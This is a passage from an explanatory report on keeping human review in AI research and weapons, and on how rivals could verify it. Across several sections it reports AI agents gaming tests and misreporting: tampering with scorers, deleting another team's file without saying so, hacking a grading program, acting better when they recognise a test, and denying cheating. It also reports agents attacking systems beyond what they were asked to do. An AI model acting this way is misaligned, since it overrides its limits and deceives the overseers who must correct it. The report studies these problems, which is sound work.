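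An analyst working by hand from the same out-of-date file could have made the same mistake, which is the best argument for blaming the data. The argument for blaming the AI is that it let a smaller staff process so many targets that nobody looked at this one again. The staffing cuts, which reached the office responsible for protecting civilians, make that more plausible, though outsiders can't settle the matter without the review. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays CNN's reporting on how slowly the inquiry moved, and Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, describe the pressure from Congress in July. Either way, a few minutes with a recent photograph would probably have saved the school and would have barely slowed the campaign.

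### Where people check AI research

To build a frontier model, a company's researchers choose what to try, write code, run experiments on the company's chips, train a large model and test it. They then use the finished model in their own work, including work on its successor. People can check this process by reviewing code before it joins the company's shared code, approving large experiments, reading the results, and deciding whether staff may use a new model and when the next training run may start.

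AI now does much of the work between those points. Anthropic reported in a 2026 paper that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of the year as in 2024, because its Claude models wrote much of it while the engineer directed and reviewed. The company said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity. Anthropic reported in its October filing to sell shares to the public that Claude had written over 90 per cent of its code in September, and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Using ratings from its own models, it estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

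An engineer who spent half an hour a day reading new code in 2024 would need more than 22 hours a day to read 45 times as much code with the same care. Engineers at Anthropic must therefore be reading new code less closely, reading only some of it, or relying on software to read it for them.

### Ninety hours of work and ten of review

Suppose one round of research takes 90 hours of work, then 10 hours of human review before anyone builds on the result. A rival that skips the review finishes in 90 hours instead of 100, so it is about 1.1 times as fast.

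Now suppose AI does the work 20 times faster and people review at their old speed. The work takes 4.5 hours and the whole round takes 14.5, so skipping the review makes a rival about 3.2 times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up the work by a factor *s*, skipping the review makes a rival 1 + *s*/9 times as fast.

| AI speeds up the work by | Round with review | Round without review | Gain from skipping |
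|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help) | 100 hours | 90 hours | 1.1 times |
| 5 | 28 hours | 18 hours | 1.6 times |
| 20 | 14.5 hours | 4.5 hours | 3.2 times |
| 45 | 12 hours | 2 hours | 6 times |
| 100 | 10.9 hours | 0.9 hours | 12.1 times |

A company that keeps the review can never work more than 10 times as fast as it did at the start, however good its AI gets, because every round still takes at least 10 hours.

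The example assumes that AI can speed up all 90 hours, but researchers spend some of that time waiting for chips to finish experiments. If they spend 40 of the 90 hours waiting, AI cuts the other 50 to 2.5, and the round takes 52.5 hours with review and 42.5 without. Skipping the review then makes the round only about 1.2 times faster. One of the main things to find out is therefore how far computing power limits research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that AI has already brought about a twofold speed-up without a shortage of computing power getting in the way, which rules out the strongest versions of the view that computing power limits research. He still finds it plausible that a shortage will slow research later.

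The example also assumes that everyone waits for the reviewers, but AI could start the next round during the review. With enough reviewers working in rotation, the company loses only the work it throws away when a review finds a fault. If that happens in one round out of ten and wastes 10 hours each time, it adds an average of 1 hour to a 4.5-hour round, so skipping the review makes a rival about 1.2 times as fast. Reviewing during the next round works well when someone can undo a bad result. It protects much less against a dangerous system, which would already be running while people decided whether to trust it.

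AI could do much of the reviewing too. If it cut the people's part from 10 hours to 2, the gain from skipping review would fall from 3.2 times to 1.4. If it made reviewing 20 times faster, matching the speedup in the work itself, the gain would return to 1.1. The reviewer would then have half an hour for a review that used to take ten hours, and would mostly be accepting one AI system's opinion of another, which is closer to being on the loop than in it. If the same company trained both systems, they may miss the same things.

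### How much faster AI research has become

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises the results. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with around 80 per cent of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative.

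A twofold speed-up is much smaller than the 20-fold one in the example. If a round that used to take 100 hours now takes 50, and review still takes 10 of them, skipping the review would make a company 1.25 times as fast. This estimate is rough because METR measured how fast models improve, not how long research rounds take. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The analysis might have shown whether human review is slowing the company down.

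Some readers doubt that AI caused the speed-up, including the blogger nostalgebraist, who made the case in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after METR's report. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models that reason at length. Anthropic's models had a similar jump in late 2025. To nostalgebraist, it looks as if Anthropic adopted the same technique later, and nobody credited AI assistance for the first jump. This is a serious objection to the 80 per cent figure, which METR itself called tentative. It's weaker against the claim that AI is helping a good deal now, since METR also thought other factors played a larger part in late 2025.

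OpenAI's data have led to a similar argument. In November the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

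In *gw's Shortform*, the commenter gw (2026) offered a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and a model that appeared around March 2026 put two years of ordinary human research into use at once. Loss can't show who did the research. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, adds that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A company could therefore speed up greatly without its loss curve showing it.

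Company leaders make the strongest claims. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He has data that outsiders lack and a company to promote, although in this essay he was arguing for going slower.

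### What a six-week delay costs

In late November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model for at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage describing the delay as "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

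The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used its model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive because of a six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median of two to three days and thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is much shorter than the delay because only one step is held up. Researchers keep finding improvements with the models they already have, so the run that starts in January uses better methods than it would have used in November.

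Anthropic also said that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, and Amodei proposed that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Lifland projects that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Like Lifland, they used the AI Futures Project's model, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. They say the delay is limited because research continues with the best model already in use,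 which is only slightly behind the one being held back.

Critics of Anthropic can take these numbers as proof that its restraint hardly matters. They also mean that a rival who refuses to match the delay gains two or three days, which is a weak reason to refuse. A check that barely slows a company is easy to keep under competition, but it also provides little extra time. It may still improve safety in other ways. Lifland's estimate measures when capabilities arrive. It doesn't measure whether the six weeks make the company's model weights harder to steal, or whether a two-week wait gives testers a chance to find a fault before a model starts work on its successor.

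### When a check saves time

The calculations so far assume that review only adds delay and never catches a problem. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives a reason to doubt that. The security start-up gave AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated, for example by tampering with the scorer or reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

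In the example above, review takes 10 hours a round. Skipping it saves those hours but lets through whatever the reviewers would have caught. If an agent cheats in 8 per cent of rounds, and finding and repairing a missed cheat takes 125 hours on average, the repairs take as much time as the reviews would have. The table gives the break-even point for four models, using Gray Swan's rates and assuming that reviewers catch every cheat.

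| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Cost of a missed cheat at which review pays for itself |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1,250 hours |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 125 hours |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 54 hours |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 16 hours |

A company that used Gemini 3.8 Flash for research would be foolish to skip the review, whatever its rivals did. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the review is worthwhile only if a missed cheat could lose the company 1,250 hours, and most would not. The self-interested case for oversight therefore weakens as models behave better, until it rests almost entirely on rare and very damaging failures. Amodei describes an incident in July, mild in its effects, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program that was grading them.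 He fears that a more capable swarm with similar faults could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The low rates may also make the models look better than they are. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) found in *Measuring alignment eval tells* that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of their behaviour from tests of their ability, often because something in the set-up looks fake. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would at work. A company also cannot replace the reviewer by asking the model what it did. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that Britain's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

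### Comparing the two kinds of speed

Firing automatically saves a ship's crew seconds in a single fight, but it doesn't make the next interceptor any faster. An AI company that finishes a round of research early has a better model to use in the next round, so a small advantage can grow. Even without that growth, a company working 1.25 times as fast as its rivals does 15 months of their work in a year. That would put it three months ahead, which is roughly the gap between the leading American companies now.

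The weapons case is also harsher because a slow human step can make some tasks impossible, such as missile defence or operating a drone that has lost its link. An agreement between rivals would not slow the missile. By contrast, a ten-hour review would not ruin an AI company, and the company would not fall behind if its rivals all spent ten hours too.

However, that comparison gets worse over time. Planned strikes will still take hours or days, so an army can keep a person involved with little delay to each strike. In AI research, the same ten-hour review holds up more work every time AI gets faster, so a rule that companies accept easily in 2026 could, unchanged, become the main thing slowing them down a few years later.

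Armies and companies may seldom need to remove a human check to get the speed they want. In the 20-fold example, cutting the review from ten hours to one makes a company 2.6 times as fast, compared with 3.2 times if it drops the review entirely. A person still gave approval in both military cases, though the Patriot operators had a minute and Israeli officers reportedly spent twenty seconds on each name.

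## Can rivals verify that human checks are still in place?

An army or an AI company can weaken a human check without abolishing it, and a rival may not notice from outside. Verification means checking that another party is keeping a rule. The first payoff table above gives a rough idea of how reliable verification has to be. Each rival scores 3 if both keep oversight, 4 if it alone drops oversight, and 2 if both drop it. Suppose A drops oversight in secret, and B catches this with probability *p* and then drops its own oversight too.

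A gets 4 if B misses the cheating and 2 if B catches it. If B catches it with probability *p*, cheating is worth 4(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 4 − 2*p* on average. Keeping the rule is worth 3, which is better only if *p* is above one half. A check therefore has to catch more than half of all cheating to deter a rival who reasons this way.

The more a rival gains by dropping oversight alone, the higher the chance of detection must be to deter it. If dropping oversight alone were worth 10, cheating would be worth 10 − 8*p*, and *p* would have to exceed seven-eighths. This is a problem for AI because skipping a ten-hour review gains a company more each time AI gets faster. In the second table, a rival that drops oversight alone harms itself and gets only 2.5, so no detection is needed to deter it.

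False alarms also raise the threshold. Suppose B wrongly concludes, with probability *q*, that an honest A has cheated, and both then drop oversight. Keeping the rule is then worth 3 − *q* to A, so *p* must exceed (1 + *q*)/2. If B misjudges an honest A one time in five, it must catch more than 60 per cent of real cheating.

### Why inspecting a weapon tells a rival so little

Inspectors have checked some weapons very well because they could measure them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the 1987 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads.

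Human control has no physical signature that a detector could pick up. A drone flown by radio and a drone that picks its own targets both have a camera, a computer and an explosive charge. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for a group of academics who want limits on military robots, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) pointed out that a ban on all armed vehicles without crews would be simple to check, since inspectors can see whether a vehicle has room for people. But few governments would accept such a ban, and a narrower one that still allows remote control is much harder to police. If a weapon can already find and track targets and needs a person only to approve the attack, they wrote, making it fully autonomous "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch".

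An inspector could find that such a drone always waits for the operator, but the army could load a different program after the inspection. The finding itself would be doubtful, because a program can hide a mode that only a particular signal turns on. Gubrud and Altmann considered it virtually impossible to verify that software contains no autonomous option, and expected states to find the attempt far too intrusive anyway.

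They did think that a rival might notice the development work. A swarm able to attack tanks or ships would need large trials, which an army would struggle to conceal. This argument is weaker for small drones. The machine-vision software that steers Ukrainian and Russian drones through jamming already follows a target to impact. An army that has this software only needs to add target selection, which it can test during ordinary fighting.

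### A sealed record of every attack

Since inspectors can't prove that a weapon is unable to act alone, Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking afterwards whether a person had ordered a particular attack. The system would work like this:

1. The operator and the commander each have a physical key with a personal code, and the weapon doesn't work without the keys.
2. The operator's console saves the video and data that the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands.
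3. A recorder on the console, which they call a "glass box" because its design is open to everyone, computes a hash of this record. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the original. The box stores the hash with the time of the command.
4. The console's box sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately logs the moment the weapon fires.
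5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit regularly, check that the boxes work and copy the hashes. The army keeps the records themselves.

If another state later suspects that an attack was autonomous, the inspectors ask for the record of that attack, recompute its hash and compare it with their copy. A match shows that nobody has edited the record since the attack. The time on the console must also be earlier than the time of firing. An enemy who stole the inspectors' database would get only meaningless strings, so the army reveals almost nothing until someone questions a strike.

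In a second piece, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argued that such records, routine inspections and ordinary intelligence gathering would together convince states that cheating wasn't worth the risk. In their 2013 paper, though, they allowed that a treaty might need stronger measures for weapons of strategic importance. They also described the scheme as initial thinking. No army has had to try it, because no such treaty is in force.

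The scheme works best for a drone that fires a missile and flies home. A small attack drone destroys its glass box when it blows itself up, leaving only the console's half of the evidence. The boxes also cover only the weapons an army registers. An army could build the same drone without a box, and investigators would then have to find the wreckage, work out whose it was, and show that no console had commanded it. Armies in Ukraine use up small drones by the hundred thousand, so most strikes would go uninvestigated.

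The army also holds the evidence, so it could refuse to hand over a record or say that a shell had destroyed the computer. That would look suspicious, and a rival might treat it as a sign of guilt, but ambiguous findings like this lead to false alarms.

Even a perfect record would prove only that somebody pressed a button. The twenty-second approvals that Israeli officers described in Gaza could all have passed this audit, with a valid key, a named operator and a command that came before the strike. Timestamps might usefully show how quickly operators approved strikes, but an army that wanted to look careful could make them wait a minute before pressing. Gubrud and Altmann wanted commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment. A video of the operator's screen would help an investigator decide whether commanders had that information, but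 not whether they used it.

### What reassures a rival can also help it attack

Secrecy would be a smaller obstacle if states could open their bases to each other. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why they seldom do. Arms cost the world about $2.7 trillion in 2016, and two rivals who both armed less could keep the same balance for less money. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state could settle its rival's fear of cheating, the usual explanation, by letting the other side inspect, and that with enough monitoring neither would need to trust the other.

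They attribute this to how much inspections reveal. An agreement has to be transparent enough to expose cheating, but secure enough that what inspectors learn can't give their government a large military advantage. An inspection that confirms a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. No agreement is possible if allowing enough access to catch cheating would always invite an attack.

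Coe and Vaynman tested this on three periods. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections, and they argue that it did so because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted broad inspections because it feared revealing how weak its forces were. The most successful agreement of that period limited only large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. During the Cold War, most deals between the superpowers likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

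In their model, a state that arms in secret can be exposed in two ways: its new weapons are ready and everybody notices, or monitoring catches the work earlier. If the weapons have a 10 per cent chance of being ready in a given period, and monitoring has a 30 per cent chance of catching the work when they aren't, the chance of exposure is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 37 per cent. It is reasonable to assume that everybody would notice new battleships. But an army that stops asking its pilots for approval flies the same drones as before, so its rival has to rely on monitoring alone.

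For autonomous weapons, the trade-off is also harshest in monitoring. To show how a drone chooses targets, an army would have to show its rival the software. The rival's engineers could then look for a paint pattern, decoy or radio signal that fools it. Glass boxes are meant to avoid this by proving something about a past attack without revealing how the weapon works.

### How often states have checked each other

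Wan and colleagues analysed 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021, using the database of the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. They sorted them into four levels:

| Level | How states check each other |
|---|---|
| Verified compliance | An independent body with rights of access, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, confirms what states report |
| Demonstrated compliance | States report on themselves, and nobody confirms it |
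| Consultation | States can raise concerns, with no binding way to settle them |
| None | The agreement has no means of checking |

The bottom level was the largest, with nearly 40 per cent of the agreements. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, limited American and Russian nuclear warheads and expired in February 2026 without a successor.

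These numbers give equal weight to a minor regional pact and a nuclear treaty, and they don't measure whether states complied. Gubrud and Altmann list several bans that have no compliance measures but that states regularly respect, including those on blinding lasers and on bullets that expand in the body. A rule on autonomous weapons could conceivably survive the same way, though these weapons are more useful than the ones those bans cover.

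Wan and colleagues conclude that verification needs mutual trust at a moment when both sides feel vulnerable. Coe and Vaynman, by contrast, hold that good monitoring makes trust unnecessary. Wan and colleagues later write that the most durable arrangements came when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way of knowing about it. This account fits the Cold War better, since the United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other in 1987 but could measure the missile in question. For autonomous weapons, Wan and colleagues see a closer precedent in the ban on biological weapons, because an ordinary laboratory can serve peaceful or military purposes. Major powers blocked a verification protocol for that ban in 2001.

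### What outsiders can see of AI development

AI has the same dual-use problem. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the dilemma this creates for states, which want to limit costly military competition but not valuable civilian uses. The chips that train a dangerous model can also run a hospital's software, so a rival can't identify a violation just by counting chips. It has to find out how they are being used.

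This may be possible. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, rated several kinds of agreement by how well states could check them, first with the means available in 2025 and then after five years of serious effort. Four of the ratings bear on oversight:

| Agreement | With the means of 2025 | After five years of effort |
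|---|---|---|
| Pool AI resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The ratings are expert judgements, and nobody has tested most of the systems behind them, but they rest on deliberately unfavourable assumptions. For example, Harack and colleagues assume that companies will be able to spread a training run over many small sites with little loss, and that armies and spies will use AI for secret work. Weapons get the low rating because they move around and do secret work, while data centres stay in one place.

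**Chips and data centres.** A data centre with thousands of AI chips is a large building that uses a lot of electricity. Satellites can photograph it, and intelligence agencies can trace the purchase of its chips. These methods already exist and need no permission. They would catch a big undeclared site but miss small, scattered ones, and they reveal almost nothing about what a known site computes.

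**Large training runs.** A rival would need the owner's cooperation to see inside a known site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for any use of thousands of AI chips over several months. Three are technical. Security features inside the chips could log what each chip does, devices on the network could copy the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure physical traces such as power use. The other three depend on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

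The technical layers would mostly work by comparing what a company declares with what its machines did. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, which is 900,000 chip-days, and declares a training run that accounts for 700,000 of them. If the power meters show that the chips were busy the whole time, the company has 200,000 chip-days to explain. Inspectors could also rerun a random part of the declared training on chips they trust and check that the results match.

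Repeating part of a training run to check it would normally force a trade-off between transparency and security, because the checker needs the company's code and data. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the rivals build and guard together. The company first gives the other side a hash of its data, which commits the company to that version without revealing the data. Later it loads the data into the neutral centre, where programs that both sides have examined confirm that the data matches the hash and test for violations. Only the result leaves the centre. This is the same method as the glass box, but it is more useful because the test can check the whole run automatically, whereas a person has to watch the operator's video to judge an attack.

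These methods are still proposals. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design and install devices outside the chips after perhaps several months of focused work. Building new features into the chips would take years and might require help from Nvidia and Huawei, and nobody can fully examine a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

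Layers help because one can catch what another misses. If each had a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation, two independent layers would have a 51 per cent chance, just above the 50 per cent that the payoff table requires, and six would have an 88 per cent chance. False alarms would add up too. If each layer had a 5 per cent chance of raising one, six layers would produce at least one false alarm against an honest rival about 26 per cent of the time, which would raise the required detection rate to 63 per cent. Baker and colleagues call their layers largely independent, but a state that could keep a small, loyal team silent might defeat both the whistleblowers and the interviews.

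**Test results.** If companies must test a model before release, everyone can see the release, and a rival can ask for the test report. Inspectors could in principle rerun the tests in a neutral data centre. They would catch a dangerous ability that the company had failed to report, but they could miss a model that recognises the tests and behaves well for them. They would also miss everything that happens before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the finished model could not have caught the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

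Fujimoto and Benz describe a more basic problem, which is that no existing method would convince all experts that an AI model is safe. Researchers can partly look inside a model and trace how it reaches its answers, but they have nothing like a neutron detector, whose reading experts on both sides accept. A rival could confirm that a company had run a test and still disagree about what the score meant.

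**Incident reports** contain what a company noticed and chose to admit, so they belong on the second of Wan and colleagues' four levels. They reveal mishaps that honest companies want others to learn from, but miss those a company conceals or never discovers. The White House has taken steps to set up an incident hotline with China, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline can stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it doesn't let either side check the other's account.

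None of these methods would show an outsider whether people still oversee the research itself. A company that lets AI run its experiments unsupervised uses the same chips and electricity as one that reviews everything. Satellite images would not show whether Anthropic had kept its promise to wait 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research. Checking rules like these requires someone inside the company.

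### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed embedded evaluators with access like that of employees, which he said would make any promise to slow down verifiable. He compared them with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving such access to a team from METR and was also working with SecureBio, another outside evaluator, and the consultancy Accenture. It said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR has six people in Anthropic's offices, with company equipment.

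METR's work on the speed of research at Anthropic, for which it took no payment, shows what such access can achieve. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work involved the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, some fifteen interviews with staff, and internal data on computing, headcount and AI use.

The access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two, adding that this was more likely too high than too low but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from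 the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, something outsiders could not have discovered by satellite.

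Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from METR's reports. It cut the report on acceleration heavily, and METR quotes it as saying the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a commercial version of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. Anthropic let METR disclose that there were cuts and say whether they affected the findings, so readers know there is evidence they can't examine but have to trust METR about it.

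OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Goodfire analyses the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for the company's own researchers, so it is closer to a contractor than a check. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Two of the assessors published detailed terms, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

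| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | Six weeks, from early December 2026 |
| Question | Do models try to subvert the people and tools that control them, and would anyone notice? | How well do OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating? |
| Limit on publishing | OpenAI can ask for cuts to confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask for cuts, and Transluce can publish nothing about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
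| Right to object | Can explain in public how the limits affect its conclusions | Will publish which access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed |

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The rule on internal models leaves a serious gap, because companies use their most capable systems internally first. OpenAI will decide on each request for more access. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce describes as independent, will receive the full findings, so people outside management should see findings that the public doesn't.

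Staff conversations are restricted too. Under the terms reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

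These limits matter especially for checking human oversight. A log may record that a reviewer approved a change, even though someone told a colleague in a message that nobody had time to read it. An evaluator who can see only the log would report that the check was in place.

The blogger SE Gyges objects to the whole approach in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably bar METR from auditing Anthropic if they applied to it. Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot turn away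 its government supervisors.

The objection about authority is right, but evaluators can deter cheating in the payoff table without the power to stop a company. They need a good chance of detecting it and the freedom to tell others, who can then respond. METR has shown some of both, since it published findings that were almost certainly unwelcome to Anthropic. The chance of detection is still weak, because two and a half people can't follow the work of a company whose AI writes over 90 per cent of its code. It is also unclear what METR would do if Anthropic redacted evidence of a clear breach, since METR's right to mention the redaction might not extend to describing the breach.

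METR also has staff or agreements at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it the nearest thing the industry has to a neutral inspector. Each company could be somewhat reassured that the same people are examining its competitor. But Chinese officials have little reason to rely on a Californian non-profit whose staff have friends at the companies, and American officials would have as little reason to rely on a Chinese evaluator. Harack and colleagues have designed a neutral data centre for verification between rival governments, but nobody has built one.

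### Auditors, and what an approval is worth

An auditor has a narrower job than an embedded evaluator, which is to check whether the company followed its own written procedures. For example, the auditor would check whether the company ran the tests it promised and whether the right person signed before staff began using the model. Companies that signed the White House Accord in September 2026 pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, and Amodei wants a law to require both. An auditor would catch a skipped test or a missing signature, but the paperwork would still be in order if the procedure was poor or the person who signed had read nothing.

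Here AI companies have a practical advantage over armies. Their software already records who approved each code change and when, so they have something like the glass box without building it. An evaluator could use these logs to estimate how long reviewers spent on each change. If ten reviewers working eight hours each approve 4,000 changes in a day, they have spent an average of at most 1.2 minutes on each. The evaluator could then identify a company where review had become a formality, but not one where reviewers spent a reasonable time looking at code they couldn't follow.

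A better test would be to plant mistakes. Airport security services do this by adding images of fake weapons to the X-rays of real luggage and counting how many the staff spot. An evaluator could slip 20 faulty changes into a company's review queue. The reviewers' approval would mean much more if they caught 16 than if they caught one. But software could catch the planted faults while the person did nothing, and reviewers who find crude mistakes may still miss a subtle one that a capable AI system has hidden. None of the published agreements with evaluators mentions such a test, although it would need little money and no new technology.

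Armies could run the same test on their own operators in training, but they are very unlikely to let a rival's inspectors plant false targets in a real campaign. Operators' behaviour in training may also be a poor guide to how they act several days into a war, when they are tired and the target list is long.

### Which rules a rival could check

Rules about large amounts of computing power for frontier AI are easier to verify than rules about autonomous weapons. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a few places for months, while a drone's software fits on a small circuit board. Verification would become harder if companies learned to train good models with far less compute or across many small sites. Weapons rules were easier to verify when they limited missiles or battleships, but the disputed rule now concerns whether a human or a machine makes a decision.

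| Rule | Autonomous weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the hardware | Easy for warships, missiles and a total ban on uncrewed vehicles, which few governments want | Partly possible now, and probably reliable after some years of building |
| Test before use | Armies do this in secret | Release is public, so a missing report shows, but use inside the company doesn't |
| Keep a dangerous mode switched off | Not possible by inspection | Only with access inside the company |
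| Have a person approve each step | Sealed records, which exist only as a proposal | Company logs exist, and evaluators are beginning to see some of them |
| Make the approval meaningful | No reliable method | No reliable method, though planted mistakes would help |

The easiest rule to check is a cap on the size of training runs. A cap might give people more time to review what AI systems do, but a company could stay within it and review nothing. Evaluators might catch that if they could read the company's messages and test its reviewers. So far two American companies have let evaluators in, on terms that the companies set and can change.

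## What happens to a restraint when a rival stops observing it?

Catching a rival that has dropped human oversight achieves little unless someone responds. In the payoff tables, B always responded by dropping its own oversight, and expecting this gave A a reason not to cheat. This is reciprocity, which means keeping a restraint because the other side keeps it, and only for as long as it does. A restraint is a decision or habit of not using a useful capability or practice, whether or not a law or agreement requires it. Armies have relied on reciprocity for more than a century, with uneven results.

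### Which restraints have lasted

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reviewed attempts to limit weapons, from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties, and asked why some held. They concluded that states must both want the restraint and be able to carry it out.

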